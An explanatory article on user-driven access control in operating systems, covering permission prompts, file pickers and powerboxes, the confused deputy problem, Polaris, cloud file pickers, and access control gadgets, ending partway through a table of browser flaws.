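# User-driven access control: granting access through pickers and system buttons instead of permission prompts

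## Permissions, prompts and access granted by the user's own action

User-driven access control is a way of deciding what an app may access on a person's device. The operating system treats an action the person takes for their own purpose, such as choosing a photo to send, as permission, and does not ask for it separately. Phones and computers have mostly asked separately, either with a list of permissions to approve before an app is installed or with a prompt to allow or deny access while the app is running. AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools, have brought back these separate requests as approval prompts.

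### Why the system asks

Modern systems isolate apps from one another, so they need a way to grant each app the access it needs. A traditional desktop program, by contrast, runs with all the permissions of the user who started it. Ka-Ping Yee's *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004) describes how someone who double-clicked an email attachment only to read it could give a worm such as MyDoom or Sobig control of their whole user account.

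Android and iOS run each app in its own process under its own user ID, and web browsers separate websites from one another. By default, an app gets processor time, part of the screen and its own storage. It can't access the camera, location, contacts or photo library until someone allows it. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) calls these protected items user-owned resources and examines how apps should get access to them. The standard is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current task needs. A broad permission, which covers a whole class of data such as every photo or contact on the device, nearly always fails to meet it.

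In early versions of Android, developers listed the permissions an app wanted in a manifest, a file packaged with the app. They chose from a set that had reached 134 permissions by Android 2.2. Users saw the list on the last page before installation and had to accept all of it, permanently, or not install the app. Apple's iOS instead prompted the user at run time, when an app first tried to use a resource. Android adopted run-time prompts with version 6.0 in 2015, but only for the permissions that Google's *Runtime permissions* classes as dangerous, such as reading the calendar. Low-risk permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, are still granted at installation without a prompt.

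A run-time prompt at least appears while the user is doing something. Google's *Permissions on Android* advises developers to delay each request as long as possible. For example, an app that sends audio messages should request the microphone only after the user has opened the messaging screen and pressed the button for sending one. To the user, who has just pressed a button to record, the prompt is redundant. But the system did not draw that button. It passes the app a touch at some point on the screen and then receives a request for the microphone, so it can't tell whether the button offered to send a message or to start the next level of a game. According to Roesner and colleagues, the fundamental problem with both manifests and prompts is that the system has no information about what the user is doing inside an app, so it can't infer consent and has to ask for it.

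### How people answer

Until 2011 nobody had good numbers on whether people read the permission lists. In September of that year Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, for *Android Permissions* (2012). In October they interviewed another 25 users, who had answered an advertisement about how they choose and use apps, in a coffee shop. Each participant installed a coupon app on their own phone while talking through what they were doing. Once they had passed the permissions page, the interviewer asked what had been on it.

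Of the 24 people whose installations counted, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and 10 did not know that it did. One said, "I don't ever pay attention. I just accept and download it." Four in 24 is 17%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 37%, which would be weak evidence on its own. But the survey gave a similar figure, with 17.5% saying they had looked at permissions the last time they installed something, even though the two groups came from different places and were tested differently.

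Comprehension was worse. Each survey respondent saw three real permission warnings, drawn from a set of eleven questions, and had to choose what each one allowed. Eight of 302 people (2.6%) got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. The interviews are stronger evidence. After participants had gone through the permissions of an app they used, the researchers asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To say that an app *cannot* do something, a user has to know that it requires a separate permission and that the app's list doesn't include it. One participant with some experience of Android development got the question wrong for this reason.

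Felt and colleagues didn't consider the permission system a complete failure, because five of the 25 participants paid at least occasional attention and understood most of what they read. Those participants' reviews might have warned others. But the researchers doubted that showing the same dialogs at a different time would help much. They suggested designs that avoid dialogs altogether, such as access control gadgets, which are buttons that the operating system draws inside an app.

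Those results describe screens that Android left behind in 2015, partly, according to *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026), because of findings like these. The run-time prompts that replaced them did better in one respect. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, put a logging app on the phones of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each and recorded about 36,000 permission decisions. People refused 16.7% of requests. They refused 12.2% of the ones they had expected and 26.9% of the ones they had not, so they were plainly not tapping at random. After 24% of their grants, however, they said they would have preferred to give the permission only temporarily, a choice that Android did not yet offer them. (Android 11 later added a one-time option for location, microphone and camera.)

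An explanation from the app roughly halved refusals in the same study, from 15.4% to 7.1%. But *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which a significant share of such explanations understated what the app was requesting. The system's own wording can also be incomplete. Android groups related permissions and shows one message for the whole group, so a prompt about making and managing phone calls could also give the app access to the phone's unique ID. When Shen and colleagues showed people the prompts and asked what an app could do after the user agreed, only 6.1% correctly identified the scope of the groups.

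A broad permission can also remain in force after the user's understanding of it has changed. For *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and followed up three times, reaching 25 of them in the last round in 2023. At first, these users thought a prompt showed what an app needed to work. Years later, after encountering targeted advertising and then AI-driven profiling, they saw the same permissions as a source of data for inferences about them, and many had given up trying to manage this. Narrower permissions would have supplied less data, but no permission design controls what companies infer from the data they do receive.

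### Admonition and designation

Yee offered an explanation of the problem seven years before Felt and colleagues measured it. In this account, everything an app might attempt is an area on a page. An irregular patch within that area represents the actions a user would accept at a given moment, and a boundary around the patch marks what the system allows. A policy fixed in advance has to serve many uses of the app, so its boundary is a crude rectangle that also includes many actions the user would not accept.

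Security by admonition, Yee's term for warning the user or asking for confirmation, is meant to stop actions that the system allows but the user would not accept. But the system doesn't know which actions those are. It may prompt about an acceptable action, which interrupts the user needlessly and teaches them to dismiss the next prompt faster, or it may fail to prompt about an unacceptable one and let the harm happen. The problem gets worse as the gap widens between what the system allows and what the user would accept. Yee concludes that security and usability conflict because systems violate least privilege, not because the two are inherently opposed.

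Under security by designation, an app starts with almost no access. When the user points something out to it, that act both gives a command and grants the authority to carry it out. Email attachments already work this way, since attaching a document also gives the recipient permission to read it. To find similar acts elsewhere, Yee advises designers to ask themselves how the user specified an action when they are tempted to ask the user whether it is acceptable. The designers can then trace the specification back to a click or a selection, and move that piece of the interface out of the app and into software the user trusts. Doing this with an ordinary file dialog produces a powerbox, a trusted file chooser that gives the app access to the chosen file only.

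Yee favors designation because users who start an exchange know why the app needs the access, whereas users responding to an app's request have to work out the reason from a line of text. The paper doesn't test this claim experimentally. The closest it comes to a trial is a report that 20 of 24 people found Polaris, an HP Labs prototype for Windows, comfortable enough for daily work, which is little evidence of whether it stopped attacks.

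Yee also identified cases that the approach doesn't handle well. A disk search tool needs access to every file, and users won't select each one. Phishing is harder to address. The user clicks a link in an email but never designates the address behind it, so the system can't tell whether they wanted paypal.com or paypai.com. Yee therefore resorts to warnings, preferably ones that inform without interrupting.

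### One photo out of 4,000

Suppose a user has 4,000 photos on a phone and wants to send one in a messaging app. The app needs access only to that photo, and the user has to choose it however the system grants access.

| Design | What the user decides | Photos the app can read | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time permission (Android 5.1 and earlier) | Accepts the app's whole permission list before installing; later chooses the photo | All 4,000, plus every later one | As long as the app stays installed |
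| Run-time prompt, full access | Answers the prompt; chooses the photo | All 4,000, plus every later one | Normally until the user revokes it in settings |
| Run-time prompt, selected photos (Android 14 and later) | Picks the limited option; marks the photo; chooses it again in the app's own gallery | 1 | Temporarily; the system ends the access in time |
| Picker | Chooses the photo | 1 | Until the app stops or the phone restarts, unless the app extends it |

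The first row makes early Android look better than it was. After writing their quiz, Felt and colleagues discovered that any app at the time could view or edit the photo library without permission.

Moving from the first row to the second improves the timing of the question and lets the user refuse permission without giving up the app, but it doesn't bring the app any closer to least privilege. The app can still read 3,999 photos that it has no use for. After two years, someone who takes 100 photos a month will have given it access to 6,400 without answering another question. The limited option in the third row, which Google's guide to partial photo access describes, solves this problem but adds steps, so a user in a hurry gets through faster by giving the app access to everything.

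A picker, a selection window that the system runs, removes that perverse incentive. The user only has to choose a photo, which they came to do anyway. All 4,000 photos appear on the screen, but the app cannot see them. Apple runs its picker in a separate process and draws it over the app, which cannot read the window or take a screenshot of it. The app receives only the chosen photo. For Android, Google's *Photo picker* gives the default access period listed in the table and documents the call an app can make to keep its access longer, for example to finish a large upload in the background.

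Time limits on access do little to protect a photo the user sends through a messaging app, because the app has to copy the photo to send it and the copy remains after access expires. Expiry protects only what the app has not yet read. Under a broad permission, that is nearly the whole library and every photo the camera adds to it. Under a picker, the app can read only the photos the user selects, so expiry adds almost no protection.

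### Origin, reference and duration

Any design that treats an action as permission has to establish that the action came from the user. If an app can fake a tap, or move a system button under the user's finger just before it touches the screen, the app can grant itself the access that the tap would have granted.

The system also has to determine what the user's action refers to. A thumbnail in a picker represents one photo. Clicking a button to find nearby deals may or may not mean that the user agrees to share their location, and a link in an email can lead to an address that the user never saw.

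A system that grants access through a user's action also has to determine how long the grant lasts. Roesner and colleagues point out that some actions imply the duration. Pressing a shutter button requires the camera once, while pressing a record button requires it until the user presses again. A backup that runs every twelve hours has no accompanying button press, so the designer has to base the limit on something else.

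## File choosers that hand over only the chosen file

To open a document, a word processor needs the user's choice of file and the operating system's permission to read it. On a traditional desktop, the user supplies only the choice. The word processor lists the folders itself, gets a file name from the user's click and opens the file with the user's full access rights. With a powerbox, the click both selects the file and gives the word processor permission to read it.

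### The powerbox step by step

Under a powerbox, an app starts with only what it needs to run: its own program files, shared libraries, fonts and a folder for temporary data. It can't read the user's documents or list the folders they are in. When the user clicks Open, the following happens:

1. The app asks the system for a file. It can specify the type of file it handles, but it can't name one.
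2. A separate process, which has the user's full access, draws the chooser in its own window. The file names appear on the screen, but the app can't read them.
3. The user selects a file, or cancels, in which case the app gets nothing.
4. The trusted process passes the app access to the selected file and to no other.

The user sees an ordinary file dialog and does nothing extra. Saving works the same way, except that the user names a new file and the app gets write access to it.

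In step 4 the app receives a capability, a reference that identifies an object and also authorizes its holder to use that object in certain ways. A program can't make up a capability as it can a file name, so it has to get one from something that already holds it. Unix file descriptors are very similar. When a program opens a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for an entry in a table only the kernel can write. The program then uses that number to read the file, with no further check on the name. It can also pass the open file to another process that couldn't have opened it itself.

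A file chooser limits an app to the chosen file only if the app has no other way to get files. An app that can open files by name, or send fake clicks to the chooser, doesn't need the user's selection.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) uses an incident from about 1977 to explain why a program should receive a file's name and the access to it together. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler used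 its own permission to overwrite the records, which the user had no right to change.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler could not reject every file name in that directory, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A list of forbidden files would have needed a new entry for each new sensitive file. Tymshare's programmers added a system call that let the compiler use either its own authority or the user's. This fixed the compiler's problem, but other programs needed more than two authorities, some of them unrelated to files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

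The compiler acted for two parties and couldn't indicate which one it was acting for when it opened a file. Hardy traced the problem to using one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorize the write. With capabilities, the user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to pass, so the attack can't begin. Hardy's later employer, Key Logic, built the KeyKOS operating system on this principle. Hardy reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

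If a file dialog returns only a name, the app has to open the file with its own permissions, which must cover every file the user might choose. If a macro or malicious document gives the app a different name, the app opens that file instead, and the system can't tell that the user never chose it.

### CapDesk and Polaris

CapDesk, an experimental desktop of the early 2000s, implemented the powerbox. Mark Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* credits CapDesk to Marc Stiegler, who wrote it in E, a programming language in which every reference to an object is a capability. Stiegler also created a companion web browser, the DarpaBrowser. According to ERights, the E project's website, David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the browser's security with sponsorship from DARPA, the US defense research agency. But CapDesk could confine only programs written for it, and most people worked in programs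 such as Word and Excel.

Polaris, the HP Labs prototype, applied the same idea to ordinary Windows XP programs without changing the programs or Windows. The user sets up a confined version of a program, called a pet, which runs in its own Windows account with very few permissions (Stiegler, Karp and colleagues 2006, *Polaris*). When the user double-clicks a spreadsheet, Polaris copies it into a folder the pet's account can reach and opens the copy in Excel under that account. A synchronizer keeps the two files identical, using the user's permissions to write Excel's changes to the original. If the user clicks File Open inside Excel, Polaris detects the dialog and replaces it with one from its powerbox.

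Copying the file avoids three problems that would arise if Windows gave the restricted account permission to use the original. Programs such as Word create temporary files next to the document, so the account would need write access to the whole folder. Users often can't change permissions on network drives. And a permission stays in place until something removes it, whereas with copying, the program can no longer change the original once the synchronizer stops, even if it stops because the computer crashed.

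Polaris also had to show which program was asking for a file. A macro virus in Excel could open a file dialog on top of a Word window, and the user might select a confidential letter, believing Word would receive it. Polaris therefore put the pet's name in the title bar of every window the pet opened, including dialogs, though this protects only users who look at title bars.

The trials were small and informal. From June 2005, 15 people at HP Labs, 10 elsewhere in the company and some outsiders used the alpha version, mostly without noticing it. One executive used it for several days before the researchers explained what they had done to the machine. Viruses ran inside some users' confined programs, and the damage those users reported stayed within the restricted account. Stiegler and colleagues don't say how many infections occurred or compare these users with people on plain Windows.

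Polaris could not run many games or the encryption program PGP. Users could always start the normal version of a program instead, but without protection. Windows allowed any program to send commands to any other program's window, so a virus in a confined program could have escaped by sending commands to an unconfined one. The June 2006 beta closed that hole, but the fix at first stopped people from copying and pasting text, and the team had to write a workaround. The beta still did not restrict network access. A virus in a confined copy of Excel could reach only the open spreadsheet, but it could send that spreadsheet to a competitor. HP had no plans to turn Polaris into a product.

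### Choosers in current systems

Apple built the powerbox into macOS. Apps in the Mac App Store must run in the App Sandbox, which limits the files they can reach, and a service outside the sandbox controls their Open dialog. After the user selects a file, this service passes the app a token created by the kernel. According to Microsoft's *Analyzing CVE-2025-31191* (2025), the token contains the file's path and other details, the kind of access granted, and a cryptographic code that shows the token is genuine. The kernel accepts the token directly, so the app can work on the original file and macOS doesn't need to make copies as Polaris did.

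On Linux, apps packaged in the Flatpak format run in a sandbox and reach the user's files through desktop portals, which are services outside the sandbox. *awesome ocap*, a list of capability projects, calls the portal's file chooser a "powerbox-like pattern". The app receives a file address, which can point into a special folder where the app sees only the files the user has chosen for it. Such an address looks like the bare name that caused the trouble at Tymshare, but it is useless to any other app. Many Flatpak apps also get access to the user's whole home folder at installation, so the chooser does not limit their access.

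Android has had a system file chooser, the Storage Access Framework, since version 4.4 in 2013. The app receives a reference to the chosen document and permission to use it. Other apps can supply documents to the chooser, so the selected file may be in a cloud service rather than on the phone.

Web browsers had a similar arrangement before CapDesk. Since the 1990s, web pages have been able to include a file input, a button that opens the browser's own file chooser. The page receives the name and contents of the chosen file but not the folder it came from, and the page's code can't make the choice for the user. Unlike the other designs, the file input doesn't let the page change the original file.

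| Chooser | What the app receives | Can the app change the original? | Access after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | A synchronized copy | Yes, through the synchronizer | Ends when the synchronizer stops |
| macOS App Sandbox | A token for the file | Yes, if the token allows writing | Ends, unless the app stored a bookmark |
| Linux file chooser portal | An address in a restricted folder | Yes, if the grant allows writing | Usually continues |
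| Android Storage Access Framework | A reference with a grant | Yes, if the document's source allows it | Ends, unless the app asked to keep it |
| Browser file input | The file's contents and name | No | Ends when the page closes |

### When one file is not enough

A spreadsheet can take figures from other spreadsheets. If the user selected only the first one, a confined program can't read the others. Stiegler and colleagues admit that their beta did not handle such linked files very well.

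Having the powerbox follow the links automatically would be riskier, because the links come from whoever wrote the spreadsheet. A stranger's file could link to the user's tax return, and opening the file would give the app access to both. That would repeat Hardy's problem, with one person supplying the name and another supplying the authority. macOS makes a narrow exception for apps that declare they need a companion file with the same name and a different extension, such as the subtitles for a movie.

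Choosing individual files is impractical for software projects, since an editor may need thousands of files and nobody will select them one by one. macOS, Android and web browsers let the user choose a folder instead, and people do the same for coding agents. The app can then read everything in the folder, including a file of passwords that the user forgot was there. On macOS and Android, it can also read files that the user adds later. The user still designates what the app can read, but that now includes files they haven't looked at. Since version 11, Android has limited the worst case by not letting apps request the top level of the phone's internal storage or the Download folder in this way.

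An app usually draws its own menu of recent files, so the system can't tell that a click on the menu refers to a file. The app can therefore open the file only if it still has access from last time. A menu of ten recent files requires lasting access to all ten, even if the user never opens any of them again. The system could avoid this by drawing the menu itself and treating a click on it as a new selection.

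### Access that has to survive a restart

The tokens that macOS gives to apps stop working when the computer restarts, because the kernel then creates a new key for checking them. Apple provides security-scoped bookmarks so that an app can keep its access after a restart, as a photo editor needs to do with its library folder. The app gives its token to a small trusted process, which checks the token and returns a bookmark protected with a long-term key that is different for each app. The app stores the bookmark in its own folder. After a restart, it presents the bookmark and receives a new token, so the user doesn't have to select the file again.

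The user's earlier choice is now stored as data on the disk, and the design is safe only if malicious code can't forge that data. In April 2024 Microsoft's researchers discovered that malicious code inside a sandboxed app could get the system to accept bookmarks for files the user had never chosen, and could then escape the sandbox altogether. macOS stopped other programs from reading the secret behind the long-term keys, but it didn't prevent every kind of tampering with that secret.

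The flaw, CVE-2025-31191, affected any sandboxed app that used these bookmarks, and the attack did not require the user to select anything. But an attack through Microsoft Office would have been complex and would have worked only if the user had macros enabled. Apple released a fix on March 31, 2025. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-14004* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists the fixed versions as macOS 15.4, 14.7.5 and 13.7.5 and version 18.4 of iOS, iPadOS and tvOS. It rates the flaw medium severity, 5.5 out of 10.

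The Open dialog worked as intended, but the attack bypassed it by faking the record of a past selection. Android and the Linux portals keep the record of lasting grants on the system's side and give the app only a reference to it, so a confined app has no bookmark to forge, and attackers would have to tamper with the system's own list.

### Cloud pickers

When the files are on a company's servers, the app asking for them is often another website. Access then usually works through OAuth, a standard that lets users give one website access to their data on another. The app requests one or more scopes, which are permissions the storage company has defined in advance, and the user must accept or refuse them all together. If the user accepts, the app receives an access token to send with its requests. With OAuth, a cloud picker can limit an app to the chosen file only if the storage company has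 defined a scope that narrow.

Google Drive has an OAuth scope called drive.file. An app with this scope can list, read and modify only the files it created and those the user has selected for it, according to Luz (2025) in *ChatGPT & other web apps may have full read access*, a report for the security company Oasis. The scope is still broader than some tasks need, since an app that only needs a copy of a document can also edit the original. An app that uses Dropbox's Chooser identifies itself with a key, without OAuth scopes, and gets back the files the user selected.

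Google also makes the narrow scope easier for developers. An app that wants to read a user's whole drive has to go through verification and a security assessment, which apps using drive.file can generally avoid. In *Google Picker API File Access*, a developer's forum post, Selvaratnam (2024) says Google suggested switching from the read-everything scope to drive.file with the picker.

Microsoft's OneDrive File Picker looks much the same to the user, but Luz found that it gave apps far more access. Every version requested read access to the entire drive when a user wanted to upload one file to an app, and write access to the entire drive when the app saved a file to OneDrive. Version 7.0 requested both even for an upload. Luz named ChatGPT, Slack, Trello and ClickUp among the affected apps and estimated that there were hundreds. The report describes no case of an app misusing this access,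 but it gives the example of an employee who applies for a job elsewhere and uploads a résumé from a work account, which may give a competitor access to everything in that account.

Users saw on a consent screen that the app would be able to open "OneDrive files", but someone uploading one file could easily take that to mean only that file. The access also lasted longer than the upload. An access token typically works for an hour, and the user can't revoke it in that time. Some apps, including ChatGPT, also received a refresh token, which extends access until the user or the company withdraws it.

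The cause is how the picker works, as described in Microsoft's *文件选取器*, the Chinese edition of its developer guide. The app first obtains a token and gives it to the picker, which uses it to display the user's files. After the user selects one, the picker returns the file's identifier, the drive it is on and a server address. The app then requests the file with a token that has the necessary permissions. The user's selection therefore only identifies the file. The app's access comes from a permission it already had, whereas in a powerbox it would come from the chooser.

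In June 2025, after the report, Microsoft announced that employees would by default need an administrator's approval to give third-party apps access to their files and sites. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025) noted that this would block employees from approving ChatGPT's access to OneDrive. The change applied only to new grants in organizations that used the default settings. An administrator who approves an app still gives it the same broad access as before.

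The rule also has a gap. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026) lists the 36 permissions that employees can't grant under the recommended default. The list includes Files.Read.All, which covers every file the employee can open, but not Files.Read, which covers the employee's own drive. Microsoft's guide lists Files.Read among the permissions an app needs to use the picker with OneDrive. Unless the organization has stricter settings, an employee can therefore still give an app access to their whole drive to send it one file. People with personal accounts have no administrator to ask.

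Microsoft's Files.SelectedOperations.Selected permission can limit an app to a single file. An app with this permission starts with no access. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator must approve the app for the permission before someone with sufficient rights grants it a role on each file through a separate request. This follows the principle of least privilege, but selecting a file in the picker doesn't grant the app access to it. Microsoft restricts an older permission with a more promising name, Files.Read.Selected, to Office 365 file handlers and tells developers not to use it for ordinary requests.

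In December 2025, a developer asked on Microsoft's question forum for an equivalent of drive.file (Berget, 2025, *Request for API with unrestricted scope to access Onedrive-files*). The accepted answer offered two "closest equivalents": the administrator's per-file permission, or using the picker and having the app work only with the files the user selected, which relies on the app to limit its own access. The answer also recommended suggesting the idea to Microsoft. Luz's *OneDrive File Picker Flaw*, a summary that Oasis last updated on May 27, 2026, still describes Microsoft as considering improvements.

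In the meantime, Luz suggests that apps accept a view-only link to a OneDrive file instead of using the picker. This is less convenient, because the user has to create the link and paste it in. But if the link opens for anyone who has it, it works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, since it both identifies one file and lets the holder read it. Unlike a macOS token, it works for anyone the app passes it to.

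## Access control gadgets, the system's own buttons inside an app

A file chooser can briefly cover an app because picking a file is a separate task, but a messaging app's shutter button has to sit inside the app, beside the conversation the photo is for. If the app draws that button, the system can't determine what a tap on it means. Roesner and colleagues proposed that the system draw the button instead, as an access control gadget (ACG). The app can position the gadget but can't redraw it or press it.

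The powerbox handled files. Gadgets extend the idea to sensors such as the camera and GPS, to the clipboard and contact list, to settings such as the one that wipes the phone, and to data inside other apps, such as a list of Facebook friends. Apps still get network access without a gadget, because the researchers thought judging network connections was too much to ask of most users. An app in their design can therefore send whatever it obtains to anyone.

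### When, who and what

In this design, the attacker is an app on the user's device, and the kernel works correctly. Roesner and colleagues sort the threats into *when*, *who* and *what*. In a *when* threat, an app uses the camera at a moment the user did not intend. In a *who* threat, access goes to a different app from the one the user had in mind. In a *what* threat, an app passes another app something the user did not specify, such as the wrong photo or a file built to attack the app that opens it.

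Gadgets control when an app gets access and which app gets it. The researchers also list the question of what content is involved, but they mostly set it aside because the receiving app has to defend itself against malicious files, and any app that already holds the user's data can leak it over the network. They also exclude cases where the user mistakes one app for another. If someone installs a fake Facebook app and taps its camera gadget, the gadget works as designed and gives the fake app the photo.

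### One click on a camera gadget

Each kind of resource has a resource monitor, a trusted component that controls the resource and supplies its gadgets. The camera monitor, for example, is the only software that can operate any of the device's cameras. The maker of the operating system must sign each monitor, and new monitors can come with new hardware, as device drivers do.

Suppose a messaging app wants a shutter button. It makes this call to the kernel:

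`EmbedACG((x, y), "camera", "take-picture")`

In the call, the app specifies the resource, the type of gadget and a position within its own part of the screen. It can also request a duration of access and choose from a few appearance options. The kernel starts the camera monitor if it isn't already running, assigns it the gadget's area of the screen and notifies it of the new gadget. The button then appears, but the app still has no access to the camera.

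When the user taps the button, the kernel sends the tap to the camera monitor, not the app. This `InputEvent` message contains identifiers for the gadget, the app and the running copy of the app. The app identifiers are anonymous, so the monitor can have the photo delivered without being told which app they refer to. The monitor takes the picture, so the app never calls the camera itself. The monitor then calls `InitContentTransfer`, and the kernel delivers the photo to the app in a `PushContent` message.

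Printing sends data out of the app instead of into it. When the user clicks a print gadget, the kernel sends the app a `PullContent` message to request the document, then passes the document to the printer's monitor.

### Why a photo and not a permission

The monitor takes the picture when the user clicks, so the grant covers only the scene the user was looking at. Giving the app the right to take one picture would be a worse design, because the app could save that right for later, when the phone was pointing at something else.

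Requiring a tap for each access doesn't work for recording a video or navigating with a map, because the app needs data continuously. For session access, the monitor adds the app to an access control list, a record of which apps may use the resource. While the app is on the list, a map app can call `GetCurrentLocation()` any number of times. The monitor removes the app from the list when the user presses the gadget again or closes the app.

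Session access gives a weaker guarantee because the user controls only when it starts and stops, not what the app reads in between or when. Permanent access uses the same list without an automatic end, so the user needs a way to revoke it when the gadget is no longer on the screen. Roesner and colleagues suggest a control panel that opens with a key combination no app can intercept, such as Ctrl-Alt-Del.

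They call one-time and session access UI-coupled, meaning it happens in direct response to something the user does on the screen. In their survey of 100 popular Android apps, 91 needed only this kind of access.

A gadget can also be a text box. The researchers built one that autocompletes entries such as credit card numbers. The user types a number or picks a suggestion, and the app receives the text only after the user moves on to something else. It never receives the suggestions the user didn't pick.

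They also rebuilt the file chooser out of gadgets. An app embeds a "Choose content" button, and clicking it opens a selection window made of smaller panels, one for each source of files. When the user selects a file in the panel they wrote for Dropbox, the kernel gets the file from that panel and delivers it to the app. The monitor that runs the selection window never handles the file, so a bug in the monitor would expose less. The selection itself grants access, unlike a click in Microsoft's OneDrive picker.

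### Whether the user saw the button

A click on a gadget is evidence of what the user wants only if the user saw the gadget. Clickjacking deceives a user into clicking a control they do not see or do not recognise. For instance, an attacker might lay a transparent "Like" button over the play button of a video. In *Clickjacking* (2012), Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, two of whom also co-authored the gadget design, tried new variants of the attack on the web and succeeded between 43% and 98% of the time. They say the root cause of clickjacking is that the attacker shows the user a sensitive control out of context.

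Roesner and colleagues have the kernel enforce three rules about what is on the screen. One of them, display isolation, prevents an app from changing or reading the gadget's pixels. Without it, a game could relabel a location button "Next level".

An app that can't change a gadget's pixels could still cover them. For example, it could put its own labels over a pair of copy and paste buttons to swap their meanings. A gadget must therefore be opaque and completely visible. If anything covers even a corner, the kernel disables the gadget and greys it out.

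An app can also trick the user by making a gadget appear where the user is about to tap, a moment before the finger lands. The kernel therefore activates a gadget only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, with a fade-in to show that it is becoming active. If the gadget moves, the kernel temporarily turns it off. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal they are waiting for, so this delay is a minimum and leaves no time to read an unfamiliar label. The researchers did not test whether the delay annoys users. They assumed it would not, as the developers of Chrome and Firefox had with similar delays.

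An app can draw a convincing copy of a gadget, but the design doesn't need to prevent this. Unlike a fake bank login page, which is dangerous because people type passwords into it, a fake camera gadget has no resource monitor behind it, so tapping it doesn't give the app access to the camera.

### Whether the user pressed it

The kernel must also rule out clicks that no person made, which were a practical problem on Android in 2012. Roesner, Fogarty and Kohno wrote a demonstration app, described in *User Interface Toolkit Mechanisms for Securing Interface Elements* (2012), that could click on its own advertisements from three ad libraries. A dishonest developer could use this technique to collect money for clicks.

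With gadgets, the kernel accepts input only from physical devices such as the touchscreen, keyboard and mouse, and sends it only to the app the user is working in, so no app can generate input for another. The kernel also draws the mouse pointer whenever it is over a gadget, so an app can't show a false pointer away from the real one. These protections assume that only people click, which is no longer true on a device where an AI agent can operate the screen.

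### Who gets the grant

A web page can contain pages from other companies, as when a newspaper's site includes an advertisement. If the advertisement embeds a location gadget and copies the newspaper's fonts and colors, readers may think they are sharing their location with the newspaper.

By default, therefore, only the outermost app can embed gadgets, because the researchers expect users to know best which app that is. It can allow an app inside it to embed gadgets for a particular resource, and the inner app can do the same for apps inside itself. Before activating gadget G for app X, the kernel checks the whole chain:

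```
CanEmbed(X, G):
    if X is outermost:                  return true
    if parent(X) has not let X use G:   return false
    return CanEmbed(parent(X), G)
```

When the game inside the advertisement tries to embed a location gadget, the kernel checks whether the advertisement has allowed this. If so, the kernel runs the same check on the advertisement. The newspaper has not allowed the advertisement to embed a location gadget, so the kernel returns false and the game gets an inactive gadget. Without this second check, the advertisement could pass on a permission it did not have.

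When the check succeeds and the user clicks the gadget, only the app that embedded it gets access. If the newspaper had let the advertisement embed a location gadget, clicking the gadget would not give the newspaper the reader's location.

### Custom, combined and keyboard versions

App designers want buttons that match their apps. One location gadget might have to serve for "search nearby", "find deals" and "check in here". But the more freely an app can redesign a gadget, the more easily it can disguise one. Roesner and colleagues weigh three policies:

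- No changes at all. The gadget is always recognizable, but developers who dislike it might request permanent access just to be able to draw their own button.
- A fixed set of colors, sizes and similar options.
- Any design, provided that reviewers approve it first, much as app stores review apps.

In their app survey, 73% of the buttons that led to access differed from a standard form only in color or size, so the middle policy would have suited most developers.

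They also tested what happens without such limits. EROS, an earlier research system, let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons and showed what each button really did in text at the mouse pointer, which the system controlled. The researchers gave 139 people a task with buttons of this kind, some of them mislabeled. Of these people, 61% said they had not noticed the pointer text, and only 44% of the others noticed that it sometimes contradicted the button. The attacks worked in 87% of trials. About half of the participants had read about the pointer text in their instructions, but this made no significant difference. The truthful pointer text therefore rarely protected people from a false label, which is the paper's best evidence for having the system draw the whole button.

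Some tasks need two resources at once, such as a photo tagged with the place where the user took it. One tap on a composition gadget grants access to both. A separate composition monitor receives the tap and forwards it to the camera and location monitors with a shared transaction number, so that the app can match the photo to the place. The composition monitor has access to neither resource. Apps can use only the combinations that the system provides, since otherwise an app that needed just the camera could embed a gadget combining everything on the phone. This limits developers little, since only five of the 100 apps combined resources, and they used just three combinations.

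Many people copy with Ctrl-C instead of a copy button, so a resource monitor can also register a key combination, a mouse gesture or a spoken command such as "Take a picture" with the kernel. When the kernel detects the command in the raw input, it notifies the monitor and identifies the app in use. The researchers built this for cut, copy and paste shortcuts and for drag-and-drop. A shortcut may conflict with an app's own commands. In a terminal, for example, Ctrl-C stops a running command, but the terminal can keep that meaning and ignore the permission that comes with it. The text editor Vi can keep using "yy" to copy a line internally, but the line reaches the system clipboard only when the user copies it with the registered shortcut or a gadget.

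### The browser flaws it would have prevented

To estimate what gadgets could prevent, Roesner and colleagues collected 631 publicly known security flaws in Chrome (2008 to 2011) and Firefox (versions 2.0 to 3.6). Memory errors, failures to check input and ways around the isolation between websites made up 61% of Chrome's flaws and 71% of Firefox's. The largest group among the rest, 44 flaws in Chrome and 26 in Firefox, involved access to user-owned resources. The researchers judged whether each of these could still occur under their design.

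| Kind of flaw | Example | Prevented in Chrome | Prevented in Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of user data | A website learns the full path of a file the user drags | 19 of 21 | 18 of 18 |
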